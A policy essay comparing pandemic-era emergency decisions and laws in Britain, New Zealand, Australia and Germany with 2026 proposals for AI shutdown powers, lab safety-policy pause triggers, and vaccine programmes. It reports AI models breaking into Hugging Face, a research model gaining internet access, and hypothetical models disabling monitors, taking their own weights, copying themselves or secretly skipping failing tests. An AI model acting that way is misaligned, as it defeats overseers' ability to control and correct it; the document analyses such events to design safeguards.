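People will disagree about the inputs. Wood compared the extra government borrowing in Britain, which official forecasters expected to peak at £660 billion, with the roughly three million years of life that might have been lost in a barely controlled epidemic. That is about £220,000 per year of life, while the health service usually pays up to £30,000 per year of life gained from a new drug. His calculation is a useful reminder that restrictions have large costs. But he attributes all of the borrowing to the restrictions, and an uncontrolled epidemic would also have damaged the economy.

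For AI, the probability is the harder input to estimate. Mengesha and colleagues note that experts' forecasts of AI progress differ by orders of magnitude. Ministers can still calculate the break-even probability and ask whether the true one is plausibly higher, which does not require a precise estimate. This test works badly for threats so large that almost any probability would justify almost any measure. In such cases, ministers should start with reversible steps that will help them learn more about the threat.

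### Who made the decisions

A rule for when to act is little use unless people know who should apply it. The UK's four governments made decisions differently, which allows a rough comparison. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, Boris Johnson and those around him often sidelined the UK Cabinet. In Scotland, the first minister, Nicola Sturgeon, decided with a small group and often left out other ministers and advisers. The Welsh Cabinet took part throughout and mostly decided by consensus. In Northern Ireland, where rival parties share power, political disputes made decision-making chaotic.

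The Welsh method worked less well than Scotland's in autumn 2020. Advisers told the Welsh government on 5 October that it needed further restrictions, and its two-week "firebreak" lockdown did not start until 23 October. Scotland's small group acted faster and avoided a nationwide lockdown that autumn. But Johnson also relied on a small group, and he repeatedly changed his mind about tougher restrictions. A small group can decide quickly but does not always do so, and it has fewer people who might spot a mistake.

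Northern Ireland shows what can happen when nobody can settle a dispute. Its government introduced a four-week lockdown on 16 October, although advisers had recommended six weeks. Ministers extended it by a week, let it lapse for a week and then brought restrictions back for another two weeks. Cases rose by 25% around the week of the lapse. Hallett described this as a correlation, so other causes may have contributed.

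The UK government also kept changing its committees. It set up new ministerial groups in mid-March 2020 and replaced them in May with one committee for strategy, another for operations and a taskforce of officials. Patrick Vallance, the chief scientific adviser, told the inquiry that it was unclear how scientific advice was reaching the groups set up in March, and that the later arrangement worked better. Ministers could have settled on a committee structure before the pandemic instead of working it out while the virus was spreading.

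### Changing course and getting out

All four governments entered the first lockdown without a strategy for leaving it. England lifted most restrictions on 4 July 2020, although advisers had warned this was risky, and the other three governments moved more slowly. None of the four planned properly for a second wave. In England, ministers limited gatherings to six people in September and introduced regional tiers of restrictions in October. Knock and colleagues estimated that these measures slowed the virus in most regions but did not reverse its growth, and a second national lockdown followed on 5 November.

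According to the same model, starting early mattered more than staying locked down longer. Extending the first lockdown by two weeks would have prevented an estimated 8,300 deaths by early December, far fewer than the 23,000 from starting all measures a week sooner. A government that acts early may therefore be able to lift restrictions earlier.

Ministers planned their exit from lockdown better in 2021, when they gave people provisional dates and explained what could change them. That February, Johnson published a plan to reopen England in four steps, at least five weeks apart. Each step depended on four tests, which covered the progress of vaccination, how well the vaccines worked, pressure on hospitals and the risk from new variants. When the Delta variant spread, he delayed the last step by four weeks.

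New Zealand had the opposite problem, because its first strategy had worked so well. When Delta reached Auckland in August 2021, the government locked down the whole country within hours, as its policy of eliminating the virus required. This time cases in Auckland did not fall to zero. The government acknowledged in early October that it was moving away from elimination, but it did not say what would end the lockdown until 22 October, more than two months after it began. The condition was full vaccination of 90% of eligible people in every health district. The government later dropped the requirement that every district reach the target, and Auckland left lockdown in early December after 107 days.

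New Zealand had a good reason to change course slowly, although its second group of commissioners criticised it for doing so. Few people were fully vaccinated in August, and abandoning elimination early could have overwhelmed hospitals. But officials could have decided months earlier what they would do if a more transmissible variant made elimination impossible. The strategy's early success made that question seem less urgent.

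### Triggers in AI companies' safety policies

Some AI developers have tried to make such decisions in advance. Their safety policies contain triggers, conditions that require or permit a stated action, such as stronger security once a model can carry out serious cyberattacks. Mengesha and colleagues note that a trigger can specify who acts and how without forecasting when the danger will arrive. They add that developers' thresholds differ widely, that outsiders cannot reliably confirm whether a model has crossed one, and that competition tends to outweigh voluntary restraint.

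OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a "Critical" level for models' hacking ability. One way a model can reach it is by devising and carrying out an entirely new attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. The company promised to "halt further development" of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026). In July 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, outside experts argued that they might already have reached the Critical level.

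In August OpenAI decided that a different model, the unreleased Astra, had reached the Critical level, and announced that it had paused some of its development work for two weeks. This was its first pause over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The trigger therefore had some effect, though it was voluntary. But OpenAI itself judged when the model had reached that level and when it was safe to resume.

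OpenAI also began rewriting the policy, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Companies have good reasons to revise thresholds written before the danger existed. But a company that can change a threshold just as its models approach it has not really committed itself. Developers could reduce this problem by publishing and explaining any change before they test the model it would affect.

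European law requires developers of the most capable models to have a safety framework, so OpenAI has a second document for that purpose. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains that the two documents overlap but may define catastrophic risk differently. A regulator who wanted to enforce the promise to halt would first have to establish whether OpenAI was legally obliged to keep it.

Anthropic did not pause in August. It argued that its safeguards already prevented behaviour that might require a pause, and pointed to a 186-page risk report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. This could be right, since better safeguards give a company less reason to stop. Still, the precaution rule suggests that developers will generally pause too rarely. A pause mostly hurts the developer, which may fall behind its rivals, while other people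 would suffer much of the damage if it carried on.

### OpenAI's September pause

OpenAI stopped again on 20 September 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. This time it paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. The company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the pause and the changes it had made. Its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the barriers that contain them. A central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

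The speed of that system is impressive, but slow shutdown was not the main problem in the summer. The time between the first sign of danger and a halt has three parts:

total delay = time to notice + time to decide + time to stop

Before the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI's staff let a test continue after the alert of 27 June, and the company resumed testing on 7 July despite a known compromise. A 35-second shutdown would not have helped either time, because nobody ordered one. Similarly, British ministers in 2020 could close the country within a day or so but took weeks to decide to.

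Fortune reported in August that another new OpenAI rule requires work to pause if nobody clears a safety alert within 30 minutes. Because work now stops by default, staff who are unsure or cannot reach their manager no longer have to justify stopping it. If the two measures work together, a model should not run for much more than half an hour after an unresolved alert. The rule would not have prevented the mistake of 27 June, because staff did review that alert. To guard against such mistakes, OpenAI could require a second person from outside the team to agree before anyone clears a serious alert.

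Neither measure would stop a copy of the model running on someone else's computers. Frequent false alarms could also lead staff to clear alerts without looking closely, so the company should track how many alerts are real. It should also set a condition for resuming after each kind of pause. After an escape, for example, training might restart only when engineers have closed the route and an outside tester has tried and failed to reopen it.

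### Britain's new Cabinet committee on AI

In November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced that he would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). The committee could prevent a repeat of two of the failures of 2020, because senior ministers would already have a place to discuss an AI emergency and the prime minister would be involved before one began.

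A Cabinet committee is better suited to setting rules than to making the first decision in a crisis. If a model were copying itself across rented computers, ministers might need hours to gather and understand the problem. The committee could decide beforehand which brief, reversible steps officials may take without asking, such as asking a cloud company to suspend an account, and which need ministers' approval. Any binding order to a company would also need a legal basis and an expiry date.

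For longer measures, the committee could agree at the start on a date to reconsider them and the evidence that would end them. It should name someone to argue against the current plan at each review, since ministers who have defended a policy in public find it hard to notice that it has stopped working. It also needs to name a deputy who can decide immediately when the prime minister is asleep or on a plane.

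## Emergency powers and the checks on them

A Cabinet committee can agree within minutes that a company should switch off a model, but the company can refuse unless a law requires it to comply. Governments also needed a law to close shops and keep people at home in March 2020, and most had only days to choose one. Their choices affected how clear the rules were, how long they lasted and whether anyone could challenge them.

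### Britain's choice of law

The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make almost any rule they need when a national emergency has begun or is about to, if existing law is too weak or too slow. The checks are strict. The rules lapse after seven days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them, and Parliament can amend them. They expire after 30 days in any case, though ministers can then make new ones.

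Ministers did not use the Act in 2020. They argued that it was a last resort for emergencies that left no time to legislate, and relied mainly on the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984. That law let the health secretary order a lockdown by signing regulations. The regulations would lapse after 28 days, not counting longer recesses, unless Parliament approved them. Boris Johnson told people to stay at home on 23 March, and the regulations took effect on 26 March. The House of Commons did not vote on them until 4 May, and MPs could approve or reject them but not amend them.

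Hallett found that ministers could act quickly by relying on public health law, but that doing so fragmented decision-making, reduced parliamentary scrutiny and confused the public. Each of the four governments was responsible for public health in its own area and so wrote its own rules, although people constantly crossed the borders. Many of the rules were too complex and extremely difficult to enforce.

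Parliament did put a time limit on the Coronavirus Act 2020, which it passed in less than a week. Under a sunset clause, the Act's temporary powers would expire after two years unless Parliament renewed them, and MPs voted every six months on whether to keep them. But the lockdowns rested on the 1984 Act, so those votes did not decide whether the lockdowns continued. The new Act also confused the police. In May 2020 prosecutors reviewed the first 44 cases charged under it and found that every charge was wrong.

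Under the 2004 Act, MPs would have voted on the lockdown within about a week, and ministers would have had to justify new regulations every month. These requirements would have been a burden in late March, but much less of one by the summer.

The 2004 Act is also the closest thing Britain has to an emergency power over AI. It covers threats to human life and to energy, communications and health services, so ministers could probably use it to close a data centre running a model that was attacking the power grid. They would have a weaker case for blocking a model that had only shown a dangerous ability in tests, because a court might not accept that an emergency was about to happen.

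### Australia and New Zealand

On 18 March 2020 Australia's governor-general declared a human biosecurity emergency under the Biosecurity Act 2015, a law designed for epidemics. The health minister, Greg Hunt, could then impose any requirement he thought necessary to control the disease, even one that conflicted with other Australian laws. He had to make these decisions himself and be satisfied that each requirement was likely to work and was no more restrictive than needed.

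Australia's Parliament could not cancel the emergency requirements set by Health Minister Greg Hunt. Each emergency period lasted at most three months, but the government could extend it without a parliamentary vote, and did so until April 2022. In May 2021 Hunt temporarily barred Australian citizens from returning from India, with a penalty of up to five years in prison. The Federal Court heard a challenge and rejected the main arguments within about a week. The law gave Hunt broad powers, and the court decided only whether they covered the ban, not whether the ban was wise.

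The prime minister, Scott Morrison, was worried about one minister holding such powers, so he had himself appointed to run the health department as well. Hunt knew, but the public did not find out until August 2022. A second decision-maker could be a sensible check, but Parliament and the courts could not take account of an appointment they did not know about.

New Zealand's government told everyone to stay at home from 26 March 2020, but no legal order fully required this until 3 April. In August the High Court ruled that the instruction was justified but had been unlawful for those nine days. By then Parliament had passed a COVID-19 law that would lapse unless members renewed it, at first within 90 days. The royal commission later asked for clearer powers, more flexibility and stronger safeguards for rights. These aims partly conflict, since a flexible power is harder to limit in advance.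 Requiring frequent renewal is one way to reconcile them, because legislators can grant a broad power knowing they can soon withdraw it.

### Germany's parliament and courts

Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, kept more control than most parliaments. On 25 March 2020 it declared an "epidemic situation of national significance", which gave the health minister special powers. The declaration had no end date at first. In November 2020 the Bundestag passed a law listing the measures that the states could order. States had to publish their reasons for each order, and each order expired after four weeks unless the state extended it. In March 2021 the Bundestag made the declaration lapse every three months unless members renewed it.

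That April the Bundestag went further and wrote a trigger into law. If a district's seven-day total exceeded 100 new cases per 100,000 people for three days in a row, a night curfew and limits on gatherings began there two days later. They ended after the figure had stayed below 100 for five working days, and the scheme expired on 30 June. The restrictions took effect without a minister's decision, so no minister could delay them. The weakness was that the trigger depended on reported cases, which rise when a district tests more people.

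German courts could act quickly. In April 2020 the Federal Constitutional Court ordered the city of Giessen to reconsider its ban on a small, distanced protest, and the protest went ahead the next day. In October 2020 courts in two states suspended rules that stopped hotels from taking guests from badly affected districts, partly because there was little evidence that hotels were spreading the virus. The Constitutional Court took longer to rule on the curfew. It refused to suspend the curfew in May 2021 and upheld it in November, almost five months after the curfew had ended.

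Sunset clauses can also end powers at a bad moment. The Bundestag let its epidemic declaration lapse on 25 November 2021, while infections were at a record high. It had replaced the old powers with a shorter list of measures, and within weeks it added more. Hungary's parliament, by contrast, set no end date when it let Viktor Orbán's government rule by decree from March 2020, though renewal votes do little to restrain a government that is certain to win them. The government gave up that power in June, but its parliamentary majority had just made it easier to declare another emergency.

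### Nine choices in an emergency law

Legislators who write an emergency power have to make at least nine choices:

| Choice | Question | Example from the pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | What has to happen before anyone can use the power? | Germany's 2021 curfew began at a set number of cases |
| Decision-maker | Who can use it? | Australia's health minister, in person |
| Scope | What can they order? | In Australia, almost anything that would control the disease |
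| Evidence | What do they have to show? | German states had to publish reasons |
| Duration | When does an order end? | Four weeks in Germany, unless extended |
| Renewal | Who can extend the power? | New Zealand's parliament, by a vote |
| Appeal | Who can overturn an order, and how soon? | German courts suspended hotel rules within weeks |
| Reporting | Whom must the government tell? | British ministers reported on the Coronavirus Act every two months |
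| Compensation | Who pays for the losses? | Germany paid quarantined workers who lost wages |

Most governments dealt with compensation separately, through grants and loans. In March 2022 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that a hotel and restaurant owner had no right to compensation under infection protection law for a closure in spring 2020. The owner had, however, received emergency aid.

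A strict limit in one part of an emergency law can make up for a loose one in another. Australia's power was very wide and Parliament could not cancel its use, so restraint depended mostly on the minister's judgement. Britain's 2004 Act grants almost as wide a power, but Parliament gets to vote on its use within days.

### AI proposals in December 2026

The US Commerce Department has already cut off access to an AI model without an AI emergency law. In June 2026, it put export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), Anthropic said officials had learned that Amazon researchers could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and use it to find and exploit software flaws. The controls covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended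 access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month. Earlier in June, President Trump had signed an executive order that expressly rejected mandatory licensing for AI models, according to Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026).

Members of Congress have since proposed several dedicated powers, but none is law. By 17 September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse with the current Congress and need to be reintroduced.

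Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. It would require large AI companies to keep the ability to shut down their models and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. The bill was in committee in late August, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act*. The FRONTIER Act went to committee the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would provide for regular outside checks on developers and for emergency orders. Its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, has since revised it, and the Republican who led the original bill with her has not formally joined the new one.

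Targeted News Service dates the draft text of the SAFE AI Act to 2 December, and Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) rated SAFE the strongest. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, but the commerce secretary could issue emergency halt orders almost immediately. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that three senators were also negotiating a bill that would let the government block unsafe models, subject to a challenge in court. They had published no text at that time.

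Anthropic has circulated its own draft AI safety bill, which leaked in October. The company confirmed that the draft was genuine, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). California published recommendations for state powers on 18 November, and the governor-elect promised to work on them with the legislature from January, according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*.

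In Britain, the Labour and Co-operative MP Alex Sobel proposed a shutdown power as an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Eleven MPs backed it, but the government had not done so when TechRound covered it in May 2026. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, had asked for similar powers in September 2025. According to Whittaker in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, the think tank wrote that the government lacked the powers it would need in a crisis and that companies' voluntary commitments were "imperfect and fragile".

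The table gives the FRONTIER Act as introduced in July, because only that version's emergency section has a detailed official summary.

| Proposal | Latest status | Trigger | Who decides | What they could order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | In House committee, August 2026 | A model resists shutdown, hides from monitoring or pursues an unintended goal, or its unintended conduct causes 10 deaths or $100 million of damage | Homeland security secretary | Limits on a model, up to shutdown |
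| FRONTIER Act | In House committee; since revised | Present or impending risk of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in one incident | Commerce secretary | Suspend or restrict development, release or internal use |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced in Senate, 3 December 2026 | None needed: every advanced model requires approval | Regulator in the Commerce Department | Refuse release |
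| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft, 2 December 2026 | "Serious and immediate danger", or failure to meet safety standards | Commerce secretary | Halt a model or block its release |
| Anthropic's draft | Circulated privately, October 2026 | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Suspend release or use |
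| California | Recommendations, November 2026 | An "emergency", not defined | The state | Immediate shutdown |
| UK amendment | Without government backing, May 2026 | "Catastrophic risk" to essential services, national security or life | Secretary of state | Shut down AI systems or data centres |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | Proposal for a UK AI bill, September 2025 | An acute AI incident | The government | Obtain information, direct companies, restrict access |

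The quoted phrase for the SAFE AI Act comes from its sponsors' November announcement of an outline, the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Bureau of AI points out that phrases like this, and California's "emergency", leave officials to decide under pressure what evidence is enough. Germany's experience suggests that a numerical trigger would not solve this problem. Germany could count reported infections, however imperfectly, but nobody has a comparable daily figure for how dangerous a model is. A legislature could still list observable events, such as a model copying its own weights, as Lieu and Moran did.

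The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) probably counts too many things as loss of control. Its definition includes any case in which a model in ordinary use pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended. A coding assistant that secretly skips a failing test to finish its job arguably meets that definition. If such behaviour is common, the homeland security secretary could justify an order against almost any large developer at almost any time, and the trigger would barely restrain the secretary. The bill also exempts structured testing. Its sponsors introduced it days after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, and a company's lawyers could argue that the exemption covers that incident.

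The FRONTIER Act has the opposite fault. It would require developers to report even incidents that had harmed nobody, but would let the commerce secretary issue an emergency order only against a threatened catastrophe. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary, says officials could therefore see a lot but act only on large events.

The two bills also differ in how an order ends. The terms of the FRONTIER Act come from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026):

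| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, July version |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | A decision that an incident has happened, after consulting two other senior officials | A preliminary decision, then a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk |
| Duration | No expiry date | 45 days for a provisional order, 90 for a final one |
| Renewal | Not needed | Only with a new finding |
| Appeal | To the secretary within 48 hours; to a federal appeals court within 60 days | Fast hearing at which the secretary must justify the order, then the courts |
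| Reporting | A report to Congress on each order, with no deadline | Each order goes to Congress, with reports every six months |
| Compensation | None | None in the summary |
| Maximum penalty | $20 million a day | $10 million per violation per day; criminal liability if wilful |

Neither fine would necessarily worry a leading developer. According to a headline in Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), Anthropic's revenue was running at about $65 billion a year in October, or roughly $178 million a day. A developer that would lose most of its income in a shutdown might find it cheaper to pay $20 million a day while it argued its case. The attorney general could ask a court to enforce the order, but criminal liability would probably persuade executives to comply sooner.

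### A shutdown order, from trigger to review

Suppose Congress had passed the Kill Switch Act as written, and hospitals were using a developer's model to schedule operations.

On Monday morning the developer's engineers discover that the model disabled a monitoring tool and gained access to its own weights while doing routine work for one customer. Nobody has been harmed. Both actions are on the bill's list, so they meet the trigger. The developer has up to 15 days to report them, but it phones the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency immediately.

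That evening the homeland security secretary consults the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence and decides that an incident has occurred. Any order must be proportionate to the incident's nature and immediacy. Suspending one customer's account would do the least damage, but nobody knows whether the model has done the same thing elsewhere, so the homeland security secretary orders a full shutdown.

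The developer stops the model, preserves its weights and records, warns the hospitals as far as it can and confirms that it has obeyed. The agency then has to check that it did, for example by inspecting the computers. Hospitals that have a backup use an older model, and the others schedule operations by hand. The bill requires officials to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when they write general rules on shutdown, but not when they issue a particular order, so the secretary might overlook the hospitals.

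The developer has until Wednesday evening to ask the secretary to reconsider. If it asks then, the secretary should answer by the following Monday, and silence counts as a refusal. The shutdown continues in the meantime. The developer can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order, but the judges have no deadline for ruling.

On the tenth day the engineers fix the fault, and an outside tester fails to reproduce it. The bill still does not require the secretary to lift the order. Under the FRONTIER Act, the order would have listed the conditions for ending it, and the secretary would have had to end it once the developer met them. But the commerce secretary might not have had the power to issue that order, because a model that had only disabled a monitor would not obviously threaten 50 lives.

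Congress could combine the better parts of each bill. An official could order a shutdown of up to three days on a shortened list of the Kill Switch Act's broader grounds. A two-week extension would require a written finding, and anything longer would require a judge to agree that the danger was serious and that a narrower order would not be enough. Each order would have to name the services that depended on the model and state the conditions for ending the shutdown. A false alarm would then disrupt services for days instead of months.

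### Whether to legislate before a crisis

Supporters argue that powers improvised during a crisis arrive late and have poor checks. Rep. Ted Lieu says Congress should pass his ‘AI Kill Switch’ bill this year because advanced models are already hacking other companies (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, said no law guarantees that developers can shut down a dangerous system.

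The pandemic supports the point about checks better than the point about legal delay. British ministers already had the power to order a lockdown in February 2020, so they did not delay for lack of a law. Legal delay seems more likely in an AI emergency, however, because health ministers at least had a law on infectious disease.

Improvised powers tended to be badly checked and badly suited to their purpose. New Zealand's nine days of unlawful lockdown are one example. Another is the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's ban on evictions, which relied on a 1944 law about stopping the spread of disease. The ban had been in force for most of a year when the Supreme Court ended it in August 2021. The export controls on Anthropic's models were similarly improvised. Officials wanted to restrict foreigners' access but cut off every American user too, because the law they used was written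 for goods crossing a border. A dedicated law could have let them order Anthropic to disable the risky capability while the company repaired the safeguards.

The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This would protect companies from officials who stretch other laws. But if Congress set the threshold for these orders too high, officials would have no other lawful way to restrict a model because of such a risk.

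### Abuse and mistakes

Officials could use a shutdown power to punish a company that had offended them or to help its competitor. Before an election, they may also be tempted to shut down a model that millions of people use for news and advice. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, thinks Anthropic's draft bill reflects a fear of such abuse, since a "capricious executive branch" has already targeted the company.

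Anthropic's draft would require a judge to decide before the Commerce Department could block a model. The department would have to make a detailed case, and the court would owe no deference to the department or to outside evaluators. The judge would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available. Hashim argues that the draft could make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now, partly because it would also prevent state courts and legislatures from suspending one on these grounds. After the criticism, Anthropic promised to revise the part on state laws.

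Going to a judge first need not be slow if the case is ready, because American courts can issue temporary orders within hours. But evaluators would have up to 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report an imminent danger, and the department would then need to prepare its own evidence. An order could come too late if a model were copying itself to other computers. A better safeguard against abuse would be to let an official act at once and require a judge to review the order within a few days, whether or not the company asked. The UK amendment is closer to this, as data centre operators would get notice where possible and could challenge a shutdown in the High Court.

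Honest mistakes are more likely than abuse. A faulty test might make a harmless model look dangerous, or officials might misread a developer's logs. Better evidence would help prevent such mistakes. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) bill would provide some by requiring the largest developers to give licensed evaluators access to unredacted records and by letting officials demand a new assessment at any time. An official considering an order could then consult an evaluator who already knew the model.

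Compensation would also make mistaken shutdowns less costly, but paying a developer for every shutdown would reward it for building something dangerous. A government could pay developers only when a reviewer found that the order was unreasonable given what officials knew at the time. It might separately help hospitals and other customers, who lose a service through no fault of their own. Developers would be more willing to report trouble early if they knew a mistaken shutdown would not ruin them.

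### Services that depend on a model

Shutting down AI models in late 2026 would disrupt far more than chatbots, because businesses also build models into software that schedules staff, answers customers and writes code. Many of these businesses could not say what would stop working. Nik Kairinos, who runs the AI monitoring company RAIDS AI, told TechRound that emergency shutdown should be a last resort, since by then people have already missed the warning signs.

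This is a good argument for graduated powers, and the Kill Switch Act reflects it. The bill would have officials consider requiring companies to be able to slow a model down, remove one of its capabilities or move customers to an earlier version. These options exist only if engineers have built and tested them. The British amendment would therefore require data centre operators to take part in emergency exercises. Bureau of AI advises companies to find out how long a shutdown takes and what it breaks, first in a discussion exercise and then, where feasible, in a live drill.

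A drill could involve switching off one model for an hour on a quiet night, with advance warning. Hospitals would learn which tasks they could not do without the model, and before officials had to issue a shutdown order, they would learn how much harm it would cause.

### Copies that an order cannot reach

The hardest objection to answer is that developers do not control some copies of their models, such as downloaded or stolen ones. An American order would also have little force against a developer in China. In the hospital example, if the model had sent its weights to a small hosting company, the secretary could not use the Kill Switch Act to give that company orders unless it sold access to the model and earned at least $500 million a year from it.

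An order to a data centre would stop some of these copies. Under Sobel's amendment, British ministers could shut down the computers running a model, whoever built it and wherever the developer was based. But a data centre has many unrelated customers, so officials would need a way to switch off particular machines. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, has proposed making cloud companies liable for escaped models that run on their hardware, according to the House of Lords Library. This would give the companies a reason to look for such models before anyone ordered them to.

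An emergency power over developers would still be useful, because an early order could stop a company from publishing a model's weights. But no order will remove a copy from a criminal's own machines. Once criminals have a dangerous model, hospitals and power companies have to fix the weaknesses it can exploit before someone uses it against them.

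## Building defences at speed: vaccine programmes and AI

Hospitals racing to fix their software before criminals can attack it are in a similar position to vaccine makers in 2020. A new vaccine usually takes at least ten years to develop, but Britain gave its first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine outside a clinical trial on 8 December 2020, less than a year after scientists published the coronavirus's genetic sequence in January.

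Reviewers who disagree about lockdowns mostly agree about vaccines, which even the US House majority praised. Hallett's *Module 4 Chair's Statement* counted vaccines among the pandemic's success stories and cited an estimate that they had saved almost 450,000 lives in England and more than 25,000 in Scotland by March 2023. Those totals depend on assumptions about how many people would otherwise have died. But the evidence that the vaccines worked is much firmer than the evidence on restrictions, because manufacturers tested them in large randomised trials. In Pfizer's trial of more than 40,000 people, 162 people given a placebo fell ill with COVID-19, compared with eight given the vaccine.

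### Operation Warp Speed

The US government started Operation Warp Speed in May 2020 as a joint programme of its health and defence departments. Moncef Slaoui, a former head of vaccines at the drug company GSK, ran the science, and an army general, Gustave Perna, ran the logistics. They backed six candidates, two from each of three types of vaccine. One type used messenger RNA (mRNA), genetic instructions that lead the body's cells to make a viral protein. Regulators had never approved an mRNA vaccine for any disease.

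A company normally waits for good trial results before it pays for mass production, because most vaccines fail. Warp Speed paid for factories and doses while the trials were still running. Suppose trials take eight months, regulatory review three and setting up production six. Done in order, these steps take 17 months. If production starts alongside the trials and regulators review the data as it arrives, leaving one month of review at the end, the total falls to nine months without shortening the trials. The government saves eight months but may have to throw the doses away. A company would rarely take that risk alone, since it would bear the whole loss while most of the benefit of an earlier vaccine went to other people.

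Warp Speed still missed its target of delivering 300 million doses by January 2021. Manufacturers had released about 64 million by the end of that month.

### The UK Vaccine Taskforce

Patrick Vallance, the chief scientific adviser, set up Britain's Vaccine Taskforce in the spring of 2020 because the health department was too busy to develop vaccines as well. In May, Boris Johnson asked Kate Bingham, who had invested in drug companies for about 30 years, to lead it. Bingham wrote in her statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that her conditions for accepting included a direct line to the prime minister, a dedicated budget and a six-month term. When she arrived, officials had already hired a management consultancy to survey the candidate vaccines, though it had no specialist knowledge of the field. She gave the job to people from the industry instead.

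The taskforce's experts started with about 190 candidate vaccines and cut the list to 30, then 23, 15 and finally seven. They dropped any vaccine that would not enter clinical trials in 2020 and checked whether each manufacturer could produce its vaccine in bulk. Price was not a major factor. Moderna wanted several hundred million dollars in advance, but the experts doubted, correctly, that it could supply Britain in meaningful quantities before the middle of 2021, so the taskforce placed only a small order.

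Bingham could negotiate with companies but not commit public money. For large contracts she needed approval from a panel of four ministers, which met at short notice. DSIT's *Opening Statement on Behalf of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025) credits the panel with speeding up decisions considerably. In July 2020 Pfizer and its partner BioNTech warned that the US government planned to requisition all their available vaccine, and that Britain had 24 hours to agree legal terms to secure its doses. Officials met the deadline because they had spent the previous weeks estimating how much the government might have to pay if the vaccine harmed people.

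The medicines regulator was involved from the start. Its chief executive sat on the advisory board that first met in April, and its staff reviewed trial data in batches as it came in. The regulator authorised Pfizer's vaccine on 2 December, just over three weeks after the company announced its results. In November the taskforce had rehearsed the whole delivery chain with pizza boxes the size of Pfizer's containers.

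Bingham and the science department both have an interest in presenting the Vaccine Taskforce as a model, but Hallett also praised it. The same government's Antivirals Taskforce is a useful comparison. Its head found funding approval frustratingly slow, and Bingham's deputy, Clive Dix, saw less enthusiasm for treatments than for vaccines, according to closing statements at the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025). This does not prove that the Vaccine Taskforce's structure made the difference, because ministers may have thought treatments less urgent once vaccines worked.

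Both programmes also depended on earlier research on SARS and MERS, which had already shown scientists what part of the virus a vaccine should target. It was luck that Vallance had worked in the drug industry, since a chief scientific adviser can come from any field.

### The arithmetic of backing several candidates

If each of n candidates has the same chance p of success, and they succeed or fail independently, then

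P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If six candidates each have a 30% chance of success, the chance that all of them fail is 0.7^6, or about 12%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 88%. Bingham's advisers put the chance lower, at 15% for a vaccine already in clinical trials. At that rate, seven candidates give a 68% chance of at least one success.

The calculation is too optimistic if one problem could defeat every candidate. Let s be the probability of such a shared failure. To keep each candidate's overall chance at p, its chance when there is no shared failure has to be p/(1 − s), and the formula becomes

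P(at least one success) = (1 − s) × [1 − (1 − p/(1 − s))^n]

With p at 30%, this gives:

| Chance of a shared failure | Six candidates | Twelve candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 88% | 99% |
| 20% | 75% | 80% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

However many candidates a government backs, the chance of success cannot exceed 1 − s, where s is the chance of a shared failure. When s is 50%, the extra six candidates add almost nothing, and the money would be better spent on something that does not share the weakness. This is why both programmes chose several types of vaccine. But this diversity was limited, because all six of Warp Speed's candidates targeted the same part of the virus, the spike protein.

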